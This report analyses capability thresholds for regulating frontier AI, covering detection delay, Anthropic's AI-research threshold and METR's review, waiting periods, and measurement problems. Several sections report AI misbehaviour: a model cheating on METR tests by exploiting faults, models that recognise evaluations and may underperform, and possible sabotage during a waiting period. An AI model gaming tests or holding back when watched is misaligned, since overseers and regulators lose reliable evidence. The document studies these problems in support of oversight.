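A test result applies to a model with the training and tools it had on the day, and people go on improving both. As a rough guide, Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can be worth 5 to 20 times the training compute. At the pace used above, a fivefold gain equals about six months of progress, or 8 points on the index, and a 20-fold gain equals about 11 months, or 15 points. Good testers already use many of these improvements, so only the ones they leave out reduce the margin. But in the quarterly example, ordinary progress takes up 3.9 of the margin's 5 points, which leaves 1.1 for later improvements to the tested model.

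Further training can add much more capability. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, yet their index scores were 22 points apart. If a regulator had treated o3 as a model it had already tested, the earlier test result would have been out of date by more than a year's progress. A capability trigger therefore needs a rule for when further training makes a model count as new.

The safety margin a model needs also depends on who improves it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can repeat the tests whenever it adds a tool or trains the model further, and a law could require this. If a developer publishes the model's parameters, anyone can train it further, and the developer may never find out. The margin for such a model therefore has to cover years of later improvements.

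### November 2026: a threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a rare public example of detection delay. In November, the relevant part of the threshold was a doubling in the pace of progress, with automation as a plausible cause. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the policy only requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" the doubling. The company must also think that continuing the trend would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

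The question had been open for most of the year. In February, Anthropic concluded that its models had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the company had relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought the survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate that research.

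Anthropic's next report, in August, covered its models up to July 15. The public version said that AI was making research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

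METR drew on much more than test scores for its wider assessment, published on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29. They conducted about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

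That estimate depends on how the analyst handles the data. Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable choices, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other factors had probably helped start it in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

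Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models, saying that the information could help other developers move faster. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it free use of their models. METR disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. The team's access makes its judgement more credible than an outsider's, but nobody outside the two organisations can check the central finding.

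Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and its position changed within two weeks in its filings with the US securities regulator. On October 26 it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had happened in the past. In an amended filing, it also said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

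On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and wrote in the system card that it did not think the model met the threshold, but was uncertain. The next day, it told investors it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this determination on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner found no separate public announcement.

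The two statements are compatible because the system card was about one model, while the filing was about the company's expected pace. The forecast let Anthropic act before its models had clearly met the test, which is how a safety margin should work. But outsiders cannot judge whether the forecast was sound, because Anthropic did not say in the filing which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. Legal risk may also have given Anthropic a reason to declare the threshold met, since companies that sell shares can be sued for leaving out known risks. A developer facing costly new duties would not have the same reason to do so.

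If METR is right that Anthropic may have crossed the threshold by July 15, the declaration came up to 118 days late. An index that rises 15.5 points a year gains 5 points in 118 days, equal to the whole margin in the earlier example.

Some delay is unavoidable when a threshold is based on the pace of progress. If progress doubles from 15.5 to 31 points a year, the best model pulls ahead of the old trend by only 1.3 points a month. Analysts then need several more models to tell a lasting change from a one-off jump, and it is still disputed which of these Mythos Preview represents. Anthropic also had to decide how much of the change was due to AI. In August it was fairly confident that other factors had caused the 2025 speed-up, so that part of the acceleration did not count toward the threshold. A law aimed at jumps from any source could skip this question and be triggered sooner.

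The threshold may also be late in another sense. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that doubling the pace of progress requires a much larger speed-up in researchers' work, and thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In the earlier figures, methods contribute a sixfold gain each year and compute a fourfold gain, for a total of 24-fold. Doubling the pace raises the yearly total to 24 × 24, or 576-fold. If compute still contributes fourfold, methods must contribute 144-fold, or about 2.8 years of ordinary progress in one year.

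Researchers also need compute for experiments, which AI assistance does not supply. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so progress in methods grows with the square root of labour. To make methods advance 2.8 times as fast, labour would have to become nearly eight times (2.8²) as productive. Cotra's own range is four to nine times at the start, and perhaps ten times now, because good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. The exact figures depend on a very simple model, but they suggest that a company could be relying heavily on AI for its research long before its overall progress doubles.

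Public benchmarks would not have revealed any of this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that they cannot measure how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring it requires evidence from inside the companies. A regulator using a threshold like Anthropic's would need the kind of access METR had.

### Waiting before internal use

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed another way to deal with the delay on November 30. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with a "speed limit" that would make a company that trained a significantly more capable frontier model wait before using it to improve the next one. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the difference as a sign of the pressure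 on AI companies from investors and competitors. Amodei called the shorter wait an experiment that may grow longer, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

The main purpose of a waiting period is to slow AI's contribution to its own development. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two.

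A waiting period could be more useful as time for testing. When tests run on a fixed schedule, a large capability gain can occur between two of them. If researchers cannot use a new model until testers have finished with it, the size of the gain matters much less for harm that comes from using the model in research. Preventing that harm then depends mainly on whether testers can finish within the waiting period.

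Fourteen days is long enough for automated tests. The longest run of the RNA task described earlier took 24 hours. The crop exercise took 16 hours, but recruiting the participants and grading their plans takes longer. METR's assessment took 78 days, longer than both Anthropic's wait and the lower end of Amodei's range. But it examined a whole company's research, and most models would not need such an extensive assessment.

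The protection is also incomplete. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's staff can still use a new model for safety and security work during the 14 days. This exemption is sensible because those teams need to study the model, but it would give a model capable of sabotage access to some of the company's systems. The wait doesn't make theft harder either. To prevent sabotage or theft, a company has to act before training ends. Anthropic did so when it postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment.

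A law that sets a fixed wait would need to specify which test results extend it and who can order an extension. Otherwise, tests could find a dangerous capability on day 13 and the company could still start using the model on day 15. The law would also need to define "significantly more capable", which is itself a capability threshold, so testers would have to measure the model to find out whether the wait applied. A safer rule would make every new model wait unless quick tests showed that it was no more capable than one already in use.

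Companies would have good reason to argue about that definition. Amodei describes six weeks as a very substantial delay in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. If it finishes a better model every two or three months, a 90-day wait would keep its researchers from using each one until the next was almost ready. A company that persuaded the regulator that its new model was only a minor update could use it months before its rivals could use theirs.

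## Whether the score measures the capability

Testing a model early enough does not help if the score is wrong. A score that is too low lets a dangerous model through, and one that is too high makes a developer pay for safeguards its model does not need. Moving the threshold makes one of these errors less likely and the other more likely.

### How often a trigger would be wrong

In an invented example, regulators test 40 models, four of which have the dangerous capability. The test flags 80% of the dangerous models (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of the harmless ones (its specificity). On average, it catches 3.2 of the four dangerous models, misses 0.8, and wrongly flags 3.6 of the 36 harmless ones.

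Harmless models outnumber dangerous ones nine to one, so only 3.2 of the 6.8 flagged models are dangerous, even though both rates look respectable. A developer could truthfully tell a court that a flagged model is slightly more likely to be harmless than dangerous.

Now a developer discovers a new training method. The testers' tools suit older models and don't bring out everything the new ones can do, so sensitivity falls to 50%.

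| | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Dangerous models missed | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| False alarms | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| All models flagged | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| Share of cleared models that are dangerous | 2.4% | 5.8% |

The test now misses half the dangerous models. Regulators would see only that it flagged about one fewer model than before, which could easily be chance. They also couldn't check the test's sensitivity directly, since that would take a set of models already known to be dangerous.

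### Scores that rise with effort

The elicitation gap is the difference between the score testers get from a model and the best score anyone could get from it. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a developer's result as a lower bound, because another team with better tools or more computing power may get a higher score. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim describes only a test set-up if it leaves out how testers elicited the score.

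In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured part of this gap at the UK's AI Security Institute. They gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models far more tokens per task than usual, summarised each model's earlier work when it grew too long for the model to handle, and let the models submit new answers almost without limit. In half the runs, they also told the models whether each answer was correct. The gains below are averages over the six models.

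| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
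| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two gains varied widely, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. Still, a larger budget mattered a great deal for some benchmarks and hardly at all for others, which makes it hard to apply one correction to every test. It mattered in cybersecurity, where all ten models tested on a set of 71 hacking exercises were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. The researchers therefore had not found the most that any of them could do.

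A fixed budget also tends to understate the capability of newer models more than that of older ones. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving as the budget grew. If a scaling insight were a better way to use computing power while answering, a test with last year's budget could miss much of the jump.

The right set-up also depends on the threat. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra attempts added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points when it was not. Someone breaking into a computer system often finds out quickly whether an attempt has worked, but someone planning a biological attack may have no such check, so the lower figure is probably the better guide for biological threats.

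*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends adding a few long, realistic tasks in which people help the model past incidental obstacles, such as a website's check that a visitor is human. The results would come closer to what a determined user could achieve, but a regulator would find them harder to compare because each trial depends on the people who helped.

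### Tests that have become too easy

METR's time-horizon suite, which rates models by how long people take to do the tasks the models can complete, came close to its ceiling in early 2026. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that even its revised suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models failed, and said it was working on harder ones.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out the next month. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the model's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide partly because the suite had few very long tasks. If a law had set its threshold at 24 hours, this result could not have shown whether the model was above it.

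METR released its expanded results in November, ten months after describing the problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The suite again includes some tasks that models cannot do.

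Longer tasks are expensive to prepare because METR's method requires people to attempt them. Timing three specialists on each of 40 tasks that take a working week would take 4,800 hours of labour. Testers can ask an expert to estimate the times instead, but that makes the scale less certain.

Ceiling effects matter less for a trigger than for a graph of progress, because a model that gets everything right has clearly passed if the pass mark is well below the top of the scale. But if harmless models also pass, developers have good reason to set the test aside, as Anthropic did with its manipulation test. The decision then depends on expert judgement until someone writes a harder test.

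A scaling insight could take a model to the top of a test's range in one release. Regulators would know that the model had crossed the threshold but not by how much, so they could not tell whether it also needed the stricter safeguards of the next level.

### Noise and scoring rules

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) observes that as a test ages, most of the useful information comes from a small number of hard questions that models have not seen. A small number of questions means a noisy score. If a model succeeds on a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error of its score is

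√(p(1 − p)/n)

and the 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way. For a model that succeeds half the time, 100 tasks give an interval of about 10 percentage points on each side. With 14 tasks it is about 26 points. *How to game the METR plot* counts just 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for leading models, so one or two more successes could raise a model's time horizon considerably. Running the same tasks again would reduce the randomness in the model's answers but not the luck of which tasks METR had chosen.

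The human times are also uncertain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. It notes that METR had no valid human timing for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated how much such uncertainty matters. Including it widened the confidence intervals by 14%, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate of progress was much more stable, with the doubling time changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

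A fixed threshold depends on the level of the measured horizon, not on its rate of growth. If the measurement is off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, a measured horizon of 24 hours could correspond to a true one of about 10 hours or 55. But an error like this shifts all models together, so their order stays the same. A law could avoid the error by naming a reference model instead of a number of hours, and covering any model that did at least as well on the same tasks.

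The choice of success rate can also determine whether a jump appears. Opus 4.6 was far above METR's earlier trend on the horizon for 50% success, but a commenter on *METR Time Horizons* points out that it was roughly on the straight line through earlier models on the horizon for 80% success. An attacker who has only one attempt would care more about the 80% figure, while one who could try repeatedly might accept a success rate much lower than 50%.

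Scoring rules can matter as much as sample size. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic tools. By cheating, METR means exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts. Counting them as failures makes sense for a test of ordinary programming, but a model that finds a weakness in its test environment has also shown some skill at hacking. If new training methods make this behaviour more common, a scoring rule written for older models could hide the ability that regulators worry about.

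### Tests in the training data

A model may score well because it has already seen the questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for this in four public base models (models before post-training) across 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a new question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted a test question as leaked only if the model reproduced the question and its reference answer in full when neither was in the input.

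Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and 85% of those in OpenBookQA, a science quiz. When the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong, ERNIE's average score fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place among the four models to last. DeepSeek's model lost 1.5 points.

This correction is too harsh on individual tests, because a model might have solved some leaked questions anyway. ERNIE's corrected score on OpenBookQA is 14%, below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. But the check also misses leaked questions that the model learned from but doesn't repeat exactly. The true effect on the average is therefore uncertain, though the change in ranking shows that uncorrected comparisons can be misleading.

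The researchers also repeated two studies of finished models. The first changed the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 76% on the original tasks to 63% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell from 84% to 68%. Some of the altered tasks may be harder, however. The second study is more telling. On nine of 63 tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro's output included rules that were in the hidden scoring tests but not in its instructions. The older Kimi-K3's output did so on one task.

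Leaked questions raise scores, so they mostly cause false alarms rather than missed dangers. But they can hide a jump if the older model had seen the test and the new one hadn't, because the two might get the same score even though the new model was much more capable. A training method that extracts more from each piece of text could instead exaggerate a jump, because it would probably help a model memorise leaked answers too.

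Regulators can keep their questions secret, and many tests for weapons knowledge are already private. Questions are hard to keep secret when testers use a model through its developer's computers, because they pass through the company being tested. Writing new questions for each round is safer but costs more.

### From benchmark scores to real-world help

Benchmarks favour the same easily checked tasks that suit reinforcement learning, so high scores may not carry over to messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the benchmark figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's.

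Those ratios are rough because the benchmark figures are estimates and the companies' work differs from METR's tasks. If a similar gap applied to dangerous tasks, a benchmark trigger would act well before a model could carry out the real task alone. That would be burdensome but safe. However, a model that can't work alone can still be dangerous if it gives a person knowledge they lack and they supply the judgement.

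Trials that compare people with and without access to the model measure this kind of help directly. The Frontier Model Forum considers them better evidence of real-world risk than automated tests, and their results can differ greatly from benchmark results. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) notes that the time horizons of leading models rose from about one hour to five during 2025 and 2026. In METR's studies of programmers over that time, the measured effect of AI on productivity went from a 20% loss to a gain of about 20%, with many caveats.

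The number of participants a study needs depends on the size of the effect it is meant to detect. Suppose 10% of novices complete a simulated attack without the model. Researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20% with the model, at the usual level of statistical significance. If each person works for 16 hours, the study takes 6,400 hours of participants' time, not counting recruitment, supervision and grading. Detecting a rise to 40% would take about 32 people per group, or roughly 1,000 hours.

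Human studies are therefore better suited to finding a large jump than a gradual increase. They are also slow to repeat. At Anthropic's recent pace of releases, the company could replace a model before a study of it lasting several months had ended. After a scaling insight, the old result would be a poor guide to the new model, and the regulator would need to start another study.

### Models that recognise a test

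Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by the AI Security Institute on two Claude models. When testers asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified tests in 12.5% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 45.5%. But Opus 4.5 mentioned a test without being asked in 11.0% of cases, and Opus 4.6 in only 2.3%. Testers who relied on these unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model recognised tests less often.

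In other results, how often models mention being tested varies with the test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 did so in about 9% of transcripts from one evaluation of its behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found extremely low rates in its tests, which it treats as a lower bound because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

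A model that detects it is being tested still gets a valid capability score if it performs as well as it can. The score is too low only if the model then performs below its ability, which researchers have observed in some experiments. It is hard to establish how often this happens in practice, because a model that holds back can look just like one that lacks the skill.

The uncertainty affects negative results much more than positive ones. If a model completes a dangerous task, it has the ability whether or not it knew about the test. If it fails, it may be unable to do the task, may have had poor tools, or may have held back. *The Evaluation Differential* similarly distinguishes evidence that a model can do something, which generally remains valid, from a finding that it stays below a threshold, which may be badly misleading if the model could suppress the relevant behaviour. Clearing a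 model under a capability trigger requires a finding that it stays below the threshold.

An outside evaluator once declined to assess whether a frontier model was properly aligned with its developer's aims. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) explains that the model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. That case concerned the model's behaviour, not its abilities, but regulators could face the same situation with a capability test. The law would then need to specify whether a model without a valid result counts as above or below the threshold. A jump in capability would make such cases more likely if models get better at recognising tests as their general ability improves, and there is some evidence that larger open-weight models are better at recognising them.

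### Does a trigger need equal steps?

Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, which limits even an accurate score. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is the same amount of warming as one from 20°C to 30°C, but nobody knows whether ten points on a benchmark represent the same improvement at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Intelligence tests have this problem too, since the spacing of IQ scores comes from a statistical convention. Capability indexes get their spacing from an assumed curve that links ability to test scores.

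METR's time horizon is measured in minutes, but equal gains in minutes are not equal gains in capability. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If each extra minute represented the same gain in capability, the 426 minutes between these two releases would be a greater advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the same increase is about 1.3 doublings.

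Logarithms do not fully solve the problem. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people two to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Lewis also uses the argument to question the 2024 acceleration. Benchmarks released from that year on concentrate on mathematics, programming and reasoning, and on average separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. METR's suite also combines short, simple tasks with longer ones that may separate models more sharply. Steady progress could therefore look faster on both measures once models reached the newer tests. That would also fit the lack of acceleration on WeirdML, a single set of problems. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive,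 but it weakens the case that two independent measures confirmed the same jump. It does not affect DeepMind's controlled comparison for Chinchilla.

A simple trigger survives the argument. It needs only an ordering and a cut-off. If f is any function that always increases, then

s ≥ c exactly when f(s) ≥ f(c)

where s is a model's score and c is the cut-off. A threshold of eight hours covers the same models whether the regulator uses hours, the logarithm of hours or any other scale that keeps the order. Lewis accepts that the ordering of models roughly holds, and notes that schools and employers mostly use exam marks just to rank people or to pass and fail them.

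Other parts of a regulatory scheme depend on each point of the score representing about the same gain in capability. These include a safety margin of 5 points below the score regulators consider dangerous, a rule that covers models within 15 points of the leader, and a threshold based on a doubling in the pace of progress. Instead of using a safety margin, regulators could act when a model can do an easier task that comes before the dangerous one, such as planning an experiment correctly.

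The ranking of models can also change with the skill tested. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software engineering version, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. A cut-off of 165 would therefore cover only Astra on the general index and only Fable on the software version. The software ranking is probably more relevant for a trigger aimed at cyberattacks. Differences of two or three points are also small compared with the usual uncertainty in these scores.

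### Who has to prove what

With a threshold of 24 hours, the burden of proof would decide whether the duty applied to Opus 4.6, because the interval for its result runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The duty would not apply if the regulator had to prove that the model was above the threshold, but it would apply if Anthropic had to prove that the model was below it. The burden of proof will decide many other cases while measurements remain this uncertain.

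There is a good argument for requiring the developer to rule out danger. The developer has the model, knows how it was trained and usually chooses the elicitation method. If the regulator has to prove danger instead, a developer benefits from a weak test, since a low score leaves the model unregulated. Putting the burden on the developer removes some of that advantage, provided that the law sets minimum standards for the test.

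Developers can reply that nobody can prove what a model will never do. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* agrees that a company can't establish a firm upper limit on what others will get from its model, and proposes narrower duties. The company should publish its score as a lower bound, along with the test conditions, and keep monitoring any model it runs itself. If it plans to publish the model's parameters, it should first test elicitation thoroughly.

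The burden of proof could also depend on the obligation. A developer that cannot rule out a dangerous capability could reasonably have to report the result, run further tests and protect the model against theft. Blocking a release does more harm than these measures if the test is wrong, so the regulator should need stronger evidence to do it. But no one can recall published parameters, so a developer should have to make the case for safety before publishing them.

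Better testing would reduce the number of doubtful cases. In the example of 40 models, regulators could run two tests and flag any model that failed either. If the errors were independent, sensitivity would rise from 80% to 96%, leaving 0.16 dangerous models undetected on average, while false alarms would increase from 3.6 to 6.8. After the new method cut each test's sensitivity to 50%, the pair would still catch three of the four dangerous models. But if both tests used the same outdated tools, they would probably miss the same models, so the second would add less than a different kind of test would.

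Outside testers can supply that difference, and they have less reason to want a low score. But their independence is currently limited. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. Anthropic's redactions also limited what METR could publish in November. Outside testers may also know less than the developer about how to get the best from a new training method. A law could require developers to share that knowledge with testers and let testers report everything to the regulator, including anything left out of the public version.

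A cautious pass mark also helps. Suppose a lower mark raises sensitivity to 95% and reduces specificity to 70%. The test then misses only 0.2 dangerous models but raises 10.8 false alarms. That many false alarms would be hard to justify if every flag stopped a release, but more reasonable if a flag led only to a closer examination. If this second assessment correctly judged 90% of both dangerous and harmless models, and its errors were independent of the first test's, 3.4 dangerous models and 1.1 harmless ones would face the full duties. The two stages together would catch more dangerous models than the original test and raise fewer than a third as many false alarms.

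It would also require thorough assessments of almost 15 models. If these included studies with human participants, some could take months, and the law would have to specify whether a developer could use or release its model in the meantime.

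## Pretraining loss and capability indexes as the number to regulate by

Thorough tests of dangerous capabilities can take months, and the results depend on who runs them. A regulator might prefer a single number that developers can measure quickly. Two candidates are pretraining loss and a capability index, which combines a finished model's results on many benchmarks. In late 2026, senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about which to use.

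### Pachocki's proposal

In a September 2026 essay, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped companies would slow down voluntarily until they had shared safety standards. The essay appeared three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

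In November, Pachocki suggested that a slowdown might work by having developers agree on common limits, using loss and other measurements. Reaching a limit would trigger an obligation to stop until the ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, after which the next limit would apply.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, whose example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. This monitoring looks for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Pachocki expects today's main methods of checking models to get less reliable as loss falls, partly because models will recognise tests more often.

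He also expects further transformative capabilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. According to 机器之心, GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased OpenAI model from November has reached 0.732. OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months at the pace since February 2026, or in almost a year and a half at the earlier pace. If the faster pace continues, companies have very little time to agree on a limit near 0.70.

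OpenAI employees soon explained that Pachocki was not proposing a specific rule. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the idea of common limits and linked it to the White House Accords, in which AI companies agreed to develop safety standards.

### Why loss is attractive

Pachocki bases his case on the link between prediction and compression. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits a computer needs to store it. OpenAI's loss has fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.732, or from 1.43 to 1.06 bits per token. Pachocki believes that most other techniques in AI use the intelligence that comes from training a good compressor.

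Unlike a compute count, loss reflects improvements in training methods. In the earlier example of a steeper scaling curve, the old method needs a million times C₀ to reach a loss of 0.50, and the new one needs only 100,000 times C₀. A compute threshold at a million times C₀ would miss the model trained with the new method, whereas a loss limit of 0.50 would cover both models. The regulator would not have to know about the new method or measure its value. Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking personally and quoted by Mowshowitz, doubts that loss is exactly the right measure for limits but thinks it is much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains explain so much of the recent acceleration in AI research.

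Developers can also forecast loss from small models, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, and measure it during pretraining. They know the final loss before they start reinforcement learning (RL), so a limit could apply before the model learns to act as an agent.

Testers don't need skill at elicitation either, because they only run the raw model over a fixed text. OpenAI has said that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's loss, according to overfeed.news. Letting the model reason for longer should therefore not change the result, although it can greatly improve scores on hacking exercises.

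Pachocki also argues that loss does not saturate as benchmarks do, and that it can give warning of abilities nobody has tested for. The second advantage matters most for sudden jumps. However, a fall in loss shows only that the model has become better at prediction, not what new abilities it has. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, said in response to OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A regulator would therefore struggle to explain to a court why the limit should be 0.70 rather than 0.65.

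### Gains that loss misses

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. He called loss an excellent research tool but listed three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The first is that loss leaves out everything a model gains from RL.

The table shows the models he used as evidence. The two companies measure loss on different texts and scales, so OpenAI's losses cannot be compared with Claude's. The last column adds public scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with their uncertainty ranges. Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

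| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index | Score on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 (117.9–130.6) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 (139.9–143.8) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 (143.9–148.9) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131.4–139.3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 (no range) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 (129.0–139.1) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 (138.1–143.5) |

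If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. It would have allowed o3 seven weeks later, although o3 scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's index. The two models' ranges on Epoch's index do not overlap either, so the gap is not specific to Anthropic's index. Moving the limit would not have helped, because stopping o3 would have required a limit of at least 0.902, only 0.002 away from the loss of GPT-4o, a model 22 points weaker than o3.

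A defender of the limit could answer that GPT-4.5 had unused potential. OpenAI had not given it the reasoning training it gave o3, and with that training it might have become the stronger model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one, which allows for this possibility. A low loss is therefore a good reason to examine a model, but regulators would have poor grounds for clearing a model because its loss is high.

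Kaplan's examples come from the period when both companies were introducing large-scale RL. Anthropic's more recent figures, which 机器之心 also reports, make pretraining loss look like a better number to regulate by.

| Anthropic model (2026) | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
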